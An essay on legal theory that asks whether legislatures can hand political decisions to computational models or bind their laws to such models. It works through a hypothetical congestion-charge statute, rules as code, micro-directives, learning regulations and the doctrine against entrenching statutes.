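# Ceding political decisions to machines, and the limits of binding law to computational models

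## The question and the terms it needs

A computational model is a procedure that a computer runs to turn data into an output. It may consist of rules that a programmer wrote by hand, a statistical formula fitted to past records, or a system that searches for the action that comes closest to a target. Public bodies already use such models to look for benefit fraud and to decide where to send the police. A legislature could go further and write a model into the law itself, so that the law requires whatever the model returns. Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, discuss several such arrangements, including a pollution limit for factories that recalculates itself as firms and their customers change their behaviour, and a scheme that shares out vaccines in a pandemic according to the latest data on the disease.

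Could a legislature tie its law to a computational model so tightly that nobody could later undo the tie? And would the public let a machine settle political matters at all? Fagan (2024), in *A View of How Language Models Will Transform Law*, answers no to the first question and, for the foreseeable future, no to the second. Both answers depend heavily on what it means for a decision to be political, to hand it over, and to be tied to a model, and an invented example helps to define these terms.

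### A congestion charge set by a model

Suppose a city council passes this law: "The charge for driving into the centre is whatever the model returns to keep traffic at 800 cars an hour." The model takes in traffic counts and returns a price, which drivers pay.

A law of this sort, written down and passed by a legislature, is a statute. Many countries call a city's own laws ordinances or by-laws, but the difference in name doesn't matter here. An amendment changes the text of a statute. For example, the council could replace 800 with 1,000. A repeal removes the whole statute, which would end the charge. Usually the body that passed a statute can amend or repeal it by another vote.

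Engineers can fit, run or update the model. Fitting it means setting its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that its output agrees with past records, which here would show how many drivers stayed away at each price the city has tried. Running it means feeding it the latest counts and reading off a price. That price may change every hour while the model and the statute stay the same. Updating it means changing its parameters, its code, its objective or the records that engineers fit it to. A model of drivers' habits will eventually need an update because habits change. *The Un-Modeled World* (Fagan, 2022) illustrates this with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go better than the best humans. If the champion Ke Jie could change the rules so that players captured pieces only at the edges of the board, he would beat the program easily until it had been retrained. A new railway line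 would similarly make the traffic model less accurate until engineers updated it.

An amendment has to go through the council, but engineers might update a model without the council's involvement, and some models update themselves.

### The political part and the technical part

The statute's one sentence contains two decisions. The first is whether to hold traffic at 800 cars an hour, rather than 500 or 1,200, and who should pay to keep it there. At 500, people who live in the centre get cleaner air, but a shopkeeper may lose customers, and a nurse whose shift ends after the last bus pays to get home. These people can agree on every traffic count and still disagree about the right number, because they want different things from the same streets. This is a political decision, meaning a choice that binds a whole community and is made between aims or interests on which its members disagree.

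After someone has set the target and decided who pays, the second decision is which charge will bring traffic to 800. This is a technical decision with better and worse answers, and a model may well find a good one faster than a committee would.

Ford (2020), in *AI for Governance Belongs in Mechanism, Not Policy*, draws much the same line in terms borrowed from software design, where engineers separate the tools ("mechanism") from the choice of what to do with them ("policy"). A sensor that detects a car and measures its speed is mechanism. Whether the driver deserves to be stopped is policy, and Ford would keep AI out of policy entirely. Fagan draws the line by consequences, calling a decision inherently political when it picks winners and losers "in a way that disrupts the status quo". The condition about the status quo is better dropped, because a council that votes to leave the charge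 alone still chooses between the shopkeeper and the resident, as does one that votes to double it.

The line is harder to hold in practice than these examples suggest. Suppose two tariffs would both bring traffic to exactly 800, but one charges every driver the same and the other charges commuters more than residents. The council left the choice between them open in the statute, so if the model returns the second, its output settles who pays, which was supposed to be a political decision. Smaller gaps leave choices to the engineering team, such as whether a delivery van counts as a car.

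Cuéllar and Huq have this in mind when they write that human judgement remains in such a law but moves "upstream", to the people who choose the goals, the data and the trade-offs before the model runs. They see this as an advantage because a machine needs an exact target, so legislators have to state publicly an aim they might otherwise have left vague. That seems right about the 800 but less convincing about the van. Cuéllar and Huq concede that the people subject to the rule may never see the human choices in it.

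### Five steps of machine involvement

"Using AI in government" covers anything from a councillor's spreadsheet to a price that no human has looked at. The scale below sorts the cases by how much the machine does, and its last column shows what happens if every human involved does nothing.

| Step | The machine... | In the case of the charge | If no human acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | advises | The model recommends a price; the council sets one | The old price stays |
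| 2 | drafts | The model writes the new tariff; the council votes on it | The old price stays |
| 3 | decides unless a human objects | The new price takes effect after a week unless an official blocks it | The new price takes effect |
| 4 | decides subject to later review | The new price takes effect at once; a court or an official may strike it down afterwards | The new price takes effect |
| 5 | decides with no review | The new price takes effect at once, and nobody has the power to hear a complaint about it | The new price takes effect |

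Cession means giving a political decision to a machine so that its output takes effect without a human decision. On this scale it begins at step three, the first step at which the new price replaces the old one if no one acts. Designers of automated systems draw the same line between a human "in the loop", whose approval the system waits for, and a human "on the loop", who watches and can intervene.

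The first two steps are already familiar. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, mention an American federal judge, Kevin Newsom, who consults AI for a second opinion on the plain meaning of words in statutes, which is step one. They also mention a Brazilian law of 2023, by their account the first written entirely by AI. That law belongs at step two, since the text became law only when human legislators passed it. In their summary, people are now governed "with" AI and will not be fully governed "by" it anytime soon.

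A high step amounts to cession only if the decision handed over is political. In *Germany*, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) describe public administration in which fully or partly automated procedures free officials to concentrate on atypical cases and on tasks that call for judgement and empathy. A tax office that computes a million ordinary assessments without anyone looking at them may stand at step four, but parliament chose the tax rates and the computer only does the arithmetic.

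The last two steps differ in whether anyone can say afterwards that the machine got it wrong. *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!* (2024) argues that courts or other bodies should be able to quash or overrule what software decides, because software has bugs and its designers will have left out considerations that matter. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) points out that if the algorithm is the law, any complaint about how the law was applied becomes a complaint about the law itself. The congestion statute has this form. A driver cannot argue that the model charged too much, because the correct charge is by definition the one the model returned. Unless some other law lets a court intervene, the council has put itself at step five, perhaps without noticing.

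Some critics would say that cession starts much lower down. Ford thinks that a machine's recommendation followed by a human signature is already too much, because the official learns that the recommendation is usually fine and that the machine can be blamed when it isn't, and the signature soon becomes a formality. On this view, a council that has accepted every price for ten years has ceded the decision at step one. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*, an opinion piece on automated decisions in public services, also complains that decisions with "meaningful" human involvement escape the legal protections that apply to fully automated ones, and that public bodies point to a human somewhere in the process whether or not that person's involvement means much.

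This worry is serious, but it concerns how officials behave, and one can confirm it only by watching them. Anyone can find the boundary at step three, however, by reading the statute. That boundary also marks a real difference in power. The lazy council can refuse tomorrow's price by not signing, whereas at step three somebody has to notice the price in time and block it, and at step five the only remedy is to change the law.

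### Pre-commitment, partial and full

"No review" at step five means that nobody can overturn a particular price, but the council can still repeal the statute. It could cede the charge completely on Monday and take it back on Friday, so we need a separate term for how firmly the council has committed itself.

Pre-commitment means restricting one's later choices to hold to a present decision. The standard example is Ulysses, who had himself bound to the mast before his ship reached the Sirens. Pre-commitment comes in degrees. The council might require a two-thirds vote to change the statute, or sign a ten-year contract with the firm that runs the model. Either would make the decision harder to reverse, but not impossible.

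Full pre-commitment is the extreme case, in which no later person or body can change the rule or its results. A pre-commitment is less than full if a later council can amend the 800 or repeal the statute, or if the engineers can update the model to pursue a different goal. Including the results makes this very demanding, because the city must also be unable to refund the money to drivers while leaving the law and the model unchanged.

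Whether such a thing is possible and whether it would be right are separate questions. *Legal Dynamism*, by Pentland and Mahari, recounts a letter to James Madison in which Thomas Jefferson argued that every law should expire after nineteen years, because the living have no right to legislate for those who come after them. He objected to perpetual law as unjust, and his objection would have force even if such law were easy to make. Partial pre-commitment can raise the same objection. Cuéllar and Huq point out that a statute able to adapt itself needs fewer repairs from later legislators, so a majority's wishes might stay in force for decades after that majority is gone.

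### The two claims

The first claim is that law cannot be fully committed in advance to computational models, because legislatures can amend the law and engineers can update the models. Fagan calls this impossibility "obvious". The second claim is that public resistance keeps AI in an assisting role. On the scale, this means people will let machines advise on political decisions (step one) and draft them (step two) but will refuse to let machines make them.

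Fagan arrives at both subjects while asking which work will remain for lawyers once language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can handle routine cases. He answers that lawyers will still have a place where a court or legislature must make a fresh choice between competing interests, because people have "not (yet)" ceded such choices to machines and the humans who make them will want to hear from other humans. He allows that societies may one day hand lawmaking to machines, much as they now let a constitution set the broad course for later laws.

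The two claims are independent, though he makes them in the same footnote and the first can seem to support the second. Suppose the first is true and the city's residents like their charge. Every new council could quickly repeal the statute, but none does. For forty years the model sets the price and determines who pays, and no human approves any of it. The first claim still holds, because the law could be changed throughout, but the second fails completely.

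In theory, the first claim could also be false while the second is true. If a constitution had a clause that nobody could alter or evade, and a legislature could attach a model of its choice to it, full pre-commitment would be possible and the first claim would be false. The public might still vote out any party that proposed to use the clause. AI would then go on advising, and the second claim would be true.

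Having the power to take a decision back, then, does not mean that anyone will use it. Fagan's further argument, that authority will always rest with humans because they could always revolt, has the same problem. By that standard, no dictator has ever taken authority from his subjects, since they could have revolted too. Almost any arrangement would pass this test, so passing it does not show that a machine is merely assisting.

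The claims also need different kinds of evidence. The first depends on what constitutions permit and how models work. The second is a prediction about behaviour and assumes that people will have a chance to refuse. Schneier and Sanders doubt that people have had much chance so far, writing that AI has spread through democratic government "largely without our notice or consent".

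## Ways of writing a computational model into law

A council that wants to use a model to set its congestion charge can write the law in at least four forms, each leaving more of the decision to the model than the one before it.

| Form | What the council might enact |
|---|---|
| A formula in the statute | "The charge is the number of cars above 800 that would enter each hour without a charge, divided by 50." |
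| Rules published as code | "Emergency vehicles pay nothing", together with an official program that applies the sentence |
| A model that sorts cases | "Drivers pay nothing if the model finds that their journey is essential." |
| A system with an objective | "The charge is whatever the model returns to keep traffic at 800 cars an hour." |

The last row is the statute from the opening example.

### A formula in the statute

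Suppose the city's engineers find that traffic falls in a straight line as the charge rises:

traffic = 1000 − 50 × charge

Traffic here means cars an hour. With no charge, 1,000 cars enter the centre every hour, and each unit of money added to the charge keeps 50 of them away. The council wants 800, so

800 = 1000 − 50 × charge

50 × charge = 200

charge = 4

Nobody could dispute the arithmetic, but people could dispute nearly everything that went into it. Before the 4 came out, somebody had to choose:

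- the target of 800;
- what counts as a car, and so whether taxis, vans and motorcycles use up part of the 800;
- where the centre begins, and which of the streets leading into it have traffic counters;
- which hour the numbers describe, since an average over the whole day could hide 1,600 cars at eight in the morning and almost none at three;
- which records to fit the line to, including which prices the city had tried and how long it waited after each change before counting;
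- the straight line itself, which gives no traffic at all at a charge of 20 and a negative number of cars above that, so it can't be right everywhere;
- how much error to accept, because if each unit of money really keeps away only 40 cars, a charge of 4 leaves 840 on the road;
- whether 800 is a ceiling or a number to hit exactly, because a council that aimed for 1,200 would get a charge of −4 and would have to pay people to drive in;
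- whether the charge keeps pace with inflation;
- whether every driver pays the same;
- what to leave out, such as the cars that now go round the centre through somebody else's street, the exhaust fumes, and the money that the charge raises.

Engineers can settle some of these questions by collecting better data. For example, they could try a charge of 8 and see whether traffic drops to 600, as the straight line predicts. More data won't settle whether everyone should pay the same. The 200 drivers who stay away at a charge of 4 include people who would just as happily take the bus and people who can no longer afford to come, but the equation counts each of them as one car fewer.

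A legislature that uses a formula fixes the calculation and leaves open the numbers that go into it. If the council wrote 1,000, 50 and 800 into the statute, the effect would be the same as writing "the charge is 4". A formula is useful when at least one number comes from outside the statute. In the version in the table, somebody has to estimate how many cars would come if there were no charge. If the city's statistics office estimates 1,100 next year, the charge becomes 300 divided by 50, which is 6.

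The council can change this result by amending the formula, but the statistics office can also change it by revising how it estimates traffic. A new method could raise the charge by half without a vote, even if the statisticians only meant to be more accurate. Still, this form delegates little. The charge takes effect without a human decision, but anyone can check it by hand, and the council has voted on every step of the calculation except the estimate.

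### Rules published as code

Most statutes contain no equation, but computers apply many of them. A tax office can't calculate a million tax bills until programmers have turned the tax law into software. The OECD, which advises its members, mostly rich democracies, on policy, says in its *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) that public authorities, service providers and software firms usually each make their own translation, so they repeat the work and don't always get the same answer.

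"Rules as code" is the proposal that the government should translate law into code once and publish the result. The OECD's 2020 working paper *Cracking the code* proposed an official version of laws and regulations that computers could read and act on. The consultation uses a narrower term, "Law as Code", for a state-authorised version that computers can execute and that stays linked to the original text. The text remains the binding law, and the code does not decide individual cases. Where the text leaves something to an official's discretion, the code has to mark that discretion instead of replacing it with a fixed rule. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand have tried some version of the idea.

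These projects differ in how far the code replaces the text, and Diver arranges them on a spectrum in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*. At the mild end, drafters add invisible labels to a statute so that a computer can tell a section from a heading, which helps people search the law without changing its meaning. Further along, software checks a draft for logical faults, such as a condition that nobody could meet. Diver welcomes both because Parliament still passes an ordinary text and people can still argue about what it means.

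The next group consists of programming languages designed for legal rules. The Dutch tax authority uses one called RegelSpraak, in which every rule has the form "result, if condition". It looks like stilted Dutch, so a tax lawyer can read it, and a computer can execute it to work out what people owe. In Catala, a language first designed for French tax law, a programmer and a lawyer write the code together, placing each piece beside the passage of law it translates. Catala has a mathematical guarantee that the program the computer runs has the same logic as the rules written in Catala. Lawyers must still judge whether those rules are a correct reading of the statute.

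The text of the congestion statute and the program can give different results. A programmer might implement "Emergency vehicles pay nothing" as "the charge is 0 if the number plate is on the ambulance, fire or police register". The program would then charge a man driving his wife to hospital in labour, because his car isn't on any of those registers. Under the text, he could argue in court that a private car on such a journey is an emergency vehicle, though perhaps he would lose. The programmer who chose the register had already decided that question against him, probably without thinking about women in labour.

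In this form, the legislature fixes the words, and programmers decide how each word becomes a condition that a computer can test. A court can overrule the programmers if the text is still the binding version, so the OECD's insistence on keeping the text binding matters a great deal. Diver doubts that this is enough in practice, since people may treat a calculator's output as the law just because the calculator is official. The code can also go out of date when the legislature amends the statute or a court reinterprets it, and it will keep producing the old answer until somebody rewrites it.

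At the far end of Diver's spectrum, the legislature would pass the code itself as law, and a computer would generate the readable text from it. The public would read this summary while officials ran the code. Diver objects that citizens' interpretations of the summary, however clever, would not affect what the program did to them, and that power would move to whoever could read the code.

### A model that sorts cases

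A programmer can write a complete rule for number plates, but not for which journeys are essential. A council that wants to exempt essential journeys from a charge could instead have officials label several thousand past journeys and fit a model to the labels. The model then estimates the probability that each new journey is essential, and drivers pay nothing for journeys above some threshold.

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) call using computational models to decide individual cases "algorithmic adjudication". For instance, a government could feed disability claimants' medical records to a model and pay every claimant whose estimated probability of qualifying is high enough. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in data without anyone specifying them. Coglianese and Lehr expect sensible use of machine learning to make government more accurate and efficient and to reduce human bias, but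 they say governments should keep ways for officials to treat the public with empathy.

Cuéllar and Huq's proposals include two further cases. In one, an agency adopts a model as its regulation for choosing which refugees to resettle, because the model can weigh more factors than an official could. Cuéllar and Huq warn that the model's designers would almost certainly be engineers who know little about the lives of refugees. In the other, a statute on money laundering names a tool for detecting it, and any bank that uses the tool is safe from liability, whether or not the tool catches anyone.

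In this form, the legislature fixes the category ("essential", "disabled", "suspicious") and leaves open what puts a person in it. The threshold is an especially important political choice, though it can easily look like a technical one. Suppose that 100 of the 800 drivers in an hour are on essential journeys. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the model might exempt 90 of the 100 but also 60 drivers who were going shopping. With a threshold of 80 per cent, it might exempt only 10 shoppers but make 40 people on essential journeys pay. Engineers can measure both kinds of mistake, but their measurements can't settle how many people on essential journeys the city should wrongly charge to stop one shopper from driving in free. If the statute doesn't name a threshold, whoever configures the software makes that decision.

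Several groups can therefore change the result without amending the statute: the officials who label the past journeys, the engineers who choose the data and fit the model, and whoever sets the threshold. A driver who complains may also find that nobody can explain exactly why the model classified her as a shopper.

A government's inability to explain its model may matter less than it seems to. American courts have long let officials rely on instruments without being able to explain them. An inspector who fines a company for storing food at too high a temperature has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't have to know how it works. A government could similarly defend its model by showing that it had tested the model and that the model worked.

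Comparing a model to a thermometer is fair in some cases. A forecast of tomorrow's traffic, for example, can be checked against the actual traffic. The comparison is much weaker for a model that classifies journeys as essential. Engineers can check a thermometer against a better one, but no instrument measures whether a journey is essential, so they can only compare the model's answers with those officials gave in the past. If the officials tended to consider cleaners' journeys less essential than doctors', a model that always matched their answers would still pass the test perfectly.

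### Rules, standards and micro-directives

In the forms described so far, a person writes the rule or at least names the category. A legislature could also state only its goal and let a machine work out what everyone has to do. The law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett developed the best-known version of this idea to address an old problem in drafting laws.

Lawmakers have traditionally had to choose between rules and standards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes them by when their content is set. The content of a rule, such as "no faster than 50 kilometres an hour", is set before people act, while that of a standard is set afterwards. If the law requires a "reasonable speed", a driver finds out whether 60 in light rain was reasonable when a court decides the case.

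The rule forbids 55 on an empty road at dawn, when it would be harmless, and allows 50 in thick fog. Legislators could add exceptions for dawn and fog, but they would have to anticipate every exception, and drivers would have to remember them all. The standard covers dawn and fog without extra drafting, but drivers have to guess how a judge will apply it.

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect that lawmakers will eventually not have to choose, because machines will produce what they call micro-directives. For speed, the process would go like this:

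1. The legislature states a goal. It might ask for as few road deaths as possible without making the average journey more than a tenth longer.
2. A machine predicts which behaviour would best serve the goal in every situation that could arise, and turns the predictions into a huge catalogue of simple commands.
3. When a driver turns into a particular street in particular weather, the machine finds the command for that situation and sends it to her: "38 here."

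The driver gets a clear instruction before she acts, as she would from a rule, but one that also fits the street and the weather, as a good judge's decision under a standard would. Once the goal is set, neither the legislature nor a court has to do anything more. Casey and Niblett conclude that the trade-off between rules and standards will disappear.

Casey and Niblett (2017) describe the process in more detail for private agreements in *Self-Driving Contracts*. The machine needs to predict which action is best in a given situation, monitor the world to detect when that situation occurs, and communicate the instruction to the people concerned. When the facts change, it issues new instructions, and a party breaks the contract by disobeying them. Car insurers already use a primitive version, in which a device in the car records how someone drives and the premium changes accordingly. Casey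 and Niblett expect public law to move more slowly, because people are more suspicious of constant monitoring when the government does it.

Penney and Schneier (2023), in *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement*, imagine a finished system that sends people instructions all day about how to cross the street, how fast to drive to work and what they may say online, and that is so complex that nobody can explain its reasoning. The instructions might also depend on who receives them. UChicago News' *Could personalized laws help create a more equal society?* reports that legal scholars, among them Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat, have considered giving each driver a personal speed limit. Two people on the same road could then have different limits, and neither could tell by looking at the other whether she was breaking the law.

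Micro-directives may not end the choice between rules and standards. By Kaplow's definition, a micro-directive is a rule, since the driver knows its content before she acts. Kaplow also treats how detailed a law is as a separate matter from when it gets its content. Casey and Niblett have described a way to make very detailed rules easy to produce. That would be a large change, but one could describe it as rules replacing standards just as well as the death of rules.

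Law & Liberty's *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation* considers the same technology and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that legislatures should use standards more. The main disadvantage of standards is that people can't tell in advance how a court will apply them, and standards lose that disadvantage if computers make it easier to search past cases and predict what a court will do. The two predictions differ mainly in who uses the computer. In Casey and Niblett's, the state uses it to issue commands. In the Law & Liberty essay, people use it to predict a decision that a judge still makes, so the judge can still surprise everyone when a case is unlike any before it.

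The legislature faces the choice between rules and standards again when it states its goal. "As few deaths as possible without making the average journey more than a tenth longer" is precise enough for a machine, but most legislators would rather vote for "safe and efficient roads", which is a standard. Somebody then has to turn that standard into numbers, and in doing so decides how many minutes of everyone's time a life is worth. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, questions the more general hope that AI could perfect legal norms until each gave a single correct answer in every case. The machine can't supply the goal, though once the goal is exact, there may be such an answer for speed limits.

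The contract version shows why this is harder for a legislature. Casey and Niblett write that in the extreme case the parties need to agree on only two things, the outcome they want and how to divide the gains from it. Two companies may agree on these quickly, but a city's residents have long argued about both.

### Regulation as a learning algorithm

A catalogue of commands still depends on predictions made in advance. Cuéllar and Huq propose that a regulation could itself be a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Such a program takes an action, receives a score (the "reward") for what happens next, and gradually shifts towards the actions that score well. Its designers choose how the reward is calculated, but they don't have to know which actions will earn a high one.

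For the congestion charge, the reward would be highest when traffic is exactly 800 cars and would fall as traffic moves away from that number. The program begins with a charge of 4. If each unit of money actually keeps away only 40 cars, the counters show 840, the reward is low, and the program tries 5. Now 200 cars stay away, traffic is 800, and the program keeps that charge. It finds the right charge without anyone having to write an equation or find out that each unit keeps away 40 cars.

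Cuéllar and Huq's pollution limit for factories would take this form. The program would allow for elasticity, which is how strongly people respond to a price and is represented by the 50 in the congestion formula. If firms found a way around one limit, the program could respond faster and more cheaply than officials could by rewriting the regulation. But the program learns by acting, so unless it can learn enough from past records or a simulation, it will sometimes impose a limit on a real factory partly to test the effect. The owner may reasonably ask why her factory was chosen for the experiment.

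In the vaccine scheme, people set the goal in advance, such as reducing the epidemic as much as possible, and the program works out who gets the doses. The program might send the first doses to students, who meet a lot of people, if reducing the epidemic means preventing infections, or to nursing homes if it means preventing deaths. The legislature would have to say which it meant, or the person who wrote the program's reward function would make that choice.

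The same is true of the charge. With the original equation, a program rewarded for raising as much money as possible would set the charge at 10. Traffic would fall to 500 cars an hour, and the city would collect 5,000 an hour instead of the 3,200 it gets from 800 cars paying 4. The streets, the drivers and the data are the same in both cases.

In this form, the legislature leaves open the rule that people have to obey, though a careful one fixes the objective. That rule depends on whoever writes the reward and supplies the data, and also on the people it governs, because the program responds to what they do. If drivers discovered that staying at home for a week lowered the charge, they could do so together without anyone's permission.

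Cuéllar and Huq see an advantage for legislators in putting a law's aim into a learning program. Usually a legislature passes a vague law and leaves the details to an agency, which may be lazy, too close to the industry it regulates, or of a different opinion. A program leaves the agency less to decide. It also leaves later legislators less influence, because they often steer a law without amending it, by cutting an agency's budget or pressuring its head, and neither has much effect on a program. Cuéllar and Huq admit that this doesn't solve the problem entirely, since legislators have to trust the programmers instead of the officials. They suggest "tripwires" to stop the program if it goes too far, and regular audits for bias, with repeal of the law as a possible penalty for failing one.

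Coglianese and Lehr put the agency in charge of the machine. According to The Regulatory Review's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, they use "regulating by robot" to mean that an agency uses machine learning to help make general rules, or even to replace some of the human decisions involved. In the United States, Congress may let an agency make rules if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. An official can understand "protect the public", but the phrase is too vague to use as a reward function, so either Congress or the agency has to make it exact. If the agency does, unelected officials set the precise objective, although an agency that chose to use the program can usually stop using it without waiting for Congress to amend a law.

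### Static and dynamic reference

Unless the calculation is short enough to print in full, a statute has to refer to a model outside its own text. A static reference names one version, as in "the traffic model that the city clerk received on 1 March". A dynamic reference takes whatever version is current, as in "the traffic model, as the transport department publishes it from time to time". Lawyers make the same distinction for building codes and technical standards, which outside bodies write and statutes adopt.

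Under a static reference, the council knows what it has voted for. The hourly charge can still vary, but the method of calculating it stays the same until the council adopts another version. If the engineers discover in April that each unit of money keeps away 40 cars rather than 50, the charge remains 4 and 840 cars keep coming until the council votes, which it may be too busy to do.

Under a dynamic reference, the engineers publish the correction and the charge goes up to 5 the next morning. Drivers pay 25% more, although no councillor has voted for the increase and the text of the statute hasn't changed. The council would probably approve of this change, since it brings traffic back to 800. But the same reference would also let the engineers count vans differently or add a discount for residents, and the council could reverse any of these changes only if it noticed them.

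A council can treat parts of the model differently. It could fix the target and the definition of a car in the statute but let the engineers re-estimate the figure of 50 whenever they liked. The council would then keep several of the political choices, and the engineers could base the technical ones on the evidence, provided that the council had correctly identified which were which.

Federal regulations in the United States can already incorporate outside material, including published data, standards and specifications, by reference. Cuéllar and Huq think that the rules of the Federal Register, the official publication for federal regulations, may make it difficult to incorporate an algorithm that keeps changing. They point out that legislators can also let a law keep up with new knowledge by writing it in open terms. The Clean Air Act, for example, directs the Environmental Protection Agency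 to set the air quality standards that are "requisite to protect the public health". What protecting health requires can change as scientists learn more, but the agency has to set a new standard each time. Cuéllar and Huq's own anti-money-laundering tool falls somewhere in between, since it would keep updating, but at the regulator's direction.

Learning programs make the distinction harder to apply. Suppose the council wants to keep control, so it makes a static reference to the reinforcement-learning program as it stood on 1 March. The code stays the same, but the program keeps learning. By September its parameters have changed, and it returns different charges from the same traffic counts than it would have in March. If "version" means only the code, the reference is static, but the council no longer knows what its law does. If "version" also includes the parameters, the council has to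 stop the program from learning, even though it chose the program because it could learn.

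## Whether a legislature can bind its successors

A council may write a model into its congestion law because the model sets better prices. It may also want to stop itself, or the next council, from interfering with them. Councillors who expect to be tempted to halve the charge just before an election could vote now for "whatever the model returns", hoping that this will prevent the cut. Whether it does depends on how far a legislature can bind itself or its successors, a question lawyers were debating long before computers existed.

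### Why anyone would want to be bound

Before Ulysses heard the Sirens' song, he had his crew's ears plugged with wax and himself tied to the mast, with orders to tie him tighter if he begged for release. The political theorist Jon Elster built a theory of self-binding on this story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In his account, people bind themselves when they set up something outside their own heads now to make it more likely that they will carry out some decision later. The rope and the crew who couldn't hear Ulysses fit this definition, but a firm resolution to ignore the song would not.

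Elster at first thought that a constitution could bind a society in much the same way. He later came to doubt this, and in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he gave two reasons. Ulysses bound only himself, but the people who write a constitution often bind others, such as a minority or a later generation. A society also has no outside enforcer. Its judges and soldiers are members of it, and if enough of them decide to ignore the constitution, nobody is left to enforce it.

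Councillors who fear their own weakness before an election are binding themselves, as Ulysses did, but those who expect to lose it and want their charge to survive are binding their opponents.

Ulysses needed to be tied up because the Sirens' song would drive him out of his mind. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that a perfectly sensible government can also need to bind itself. For example, a firm can spend 100 on a factory that will earn 120, and the government promises not to tax the factory.

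1. If the firm builds and the government keeps its promise, the firm gains 20.
2. Once the factory is standing, the government does better by taxing it 50. The firm can't get its 100 back, and it would rather run the factory for the remaining 70 than close it and earn nothing.
3. The firm would then have spent 100 to get 70, a loss of 30.
4. The firm works all this out in advance and doesn't build.

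The government collects nothing and there is no factory, although nobody has acted foolishly. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is best at the start but stops being best once other people have relied on it. If the government could make itself unable to take more than 10, the firm would build and gain 10, and the government would collect 10. The power to tax 50 therefore leaves the government with less money than it would have without it.

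One of Kydland and Prescott's examples is houses on a flood plain. It may be best for nobody to build there, and a government can announce that it will never pay for flood defences. But once families have moved in, it makes sense to protect them, and people who foresee this will build. Kydland and Prescott wanted governments to follow rules that are slow to change. They suggested, for instance, that Congress could pass rules for economic policy that took effect only after two years, but a Congress that wanted to act sooner could repeal the delay.

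### The doctrine against binding successors

Anglo-American law has long held that, as the United States Supreme Court put it in 1996, "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors". William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, reasoned that an earlier Parliament able to bind a later one would be its superior, and that Parliament has no superior. The doctrine forbids legislatures to entrench their statutes, that is, to make them harder to change than ordinary law. When no interpretation can reconcile two statutes, courts follow the later one.

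An Ohio statute, for example, "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County. The Supreme Court held in 1879 that the legislature could not bind later legislatures in this way. If a legislature passed the congestion law and added "no later legislature may amend this statute", that clause would have no legal effect.

A milder provision can work, such as the one in the National Emergencies Act, an American statute on the president's emergency powers. Under the Act, no later law overrides it unless that law refers to the Act and declares that it overrides it. A simple majority can still repeal the Act explicitly. A legislature could protect a model in the same way against later statutes that contradict the model without mentioning it.

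### The case for letting legislatures bind each other

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argue that American law should abandon the doctrine. Their case rests on five premises:

1. A legislature can write a statute that a later simple majority has no lawful way to repeal.
2. Such statutes can do good.
3. The Constitution doesn't forbid them.
4. They interfere with later majorities in much the same way as ordinary laws do.
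5. They are no more dangerous than the other powers that legislatures already have.

Doubts about whether entrenchment is possible start with a two-step way around it. Suppose a statute bans bicycles from a park and adds that only a two-thirds vote can repeal the ban. A later majority could first repeal the two-thirds requirement and then the ban. Posner and Vermeule block this by making the requirement cover itself, so that repealing either the ban or the requirement takes a two-thirds vote.

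The later majority could also evade the statute without changing it. It could order the police to ignore cyclists, rename the park a "recreational area", or cut the property tax of anyone fined for cycling. Posner and Vermeule answer that courts constantly have to judge whether one law evades another, and that if evasion made entrenchment impossible, it would make constitutions impossible too. This is a good defence of entrenchment as a legal idea, but not of full pre-commitment, which covers a law's results as well as its text. A tax cut that repays the fines changes the results unless somebody challenges it and wins. Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes.

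The benefits of binding a successor are easier to accept. Lenders may charge a government less interest if only a supermajority can cancel the debt, just as the firm would build its factory if it could rely on the tax promise. Legislators may also want protection from their own voters. Members of Congress who agree that the country has too many military bases will still fight for the one in their own district, so Congress has let an outside body choose which bases to close.

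In their constitutional argument, opponents of entrenchment appeal to Blackstone's idea that every legislature has equal authority. Posner and Vermeule reply that a rule letting each legislature bind the next would also treat them all equally. They add that nobody objects to sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date, although these also decide something on a later legislature's behalf. The comparison seems weak, because a later majority can pass an expiring law again but has to live with an entrenched law it dislikes. Posner and Vermeule call this kind of reply circular, because it assumes that later majorities are entitled to get their way by passing laws. But later majorities have the last word under a sunset clause and not under entrenchment, whether or not they are entitled to it.

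Posner and Vermeule have a better comparison for the fourth premise. Instead of entrenching its ban on bicycles, the legislature could replace the park's smooth paths with gravel. A later majority that wanted bicycles might then be unwilling to pay for new paths. Either way, the earlier legislature has kept bicycles out. Nobody thinks the gravel is unlawful, so it is unclear why the entrenched ban should be.

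Posner and Vermeule report the legal scholar Michael Klarman's distinction between governing the present, which unavoidably affects the future, and trying to control the future directly. They reply that entrenchment is also useful in the present, for example by making promises credible. But governing the present and entrenching a rule also differ in who decides later. A majority faced with gravel can judge for itself whether cycling is worth the price of new paths, while under the two-thirds rule it needs the consent of people who disagree with it, and just over a third of the legislature can refuse whatever it offers to pay.

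Posner and Vermeule illustrate the danger with a temporary majority that entrenches "no more tax increases, ever". They point out that the same majority could already give the treasury away or abolish the army, and that nobody relies on a constitutional ban to prevent either. The comparison is partly fair, but after either act a later majority could at least raise taxes and start rebuilding the army.

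Posner and Vermeule's best working example is the United States Senate, where ending debate on most matters takes 60 votes out of 100. Another rule keeps the Senate's rules in force until senators change them under those rules. In 2002 Posner and Vermeule wrote that later Senates had obeyed. In 2013, however, a simple majority left the text of the debate rule unchanged but voted to interpret it as no longer requiring 60 votes for most nominations, and in 2017 another majority did the same for Supreme Court nominations.

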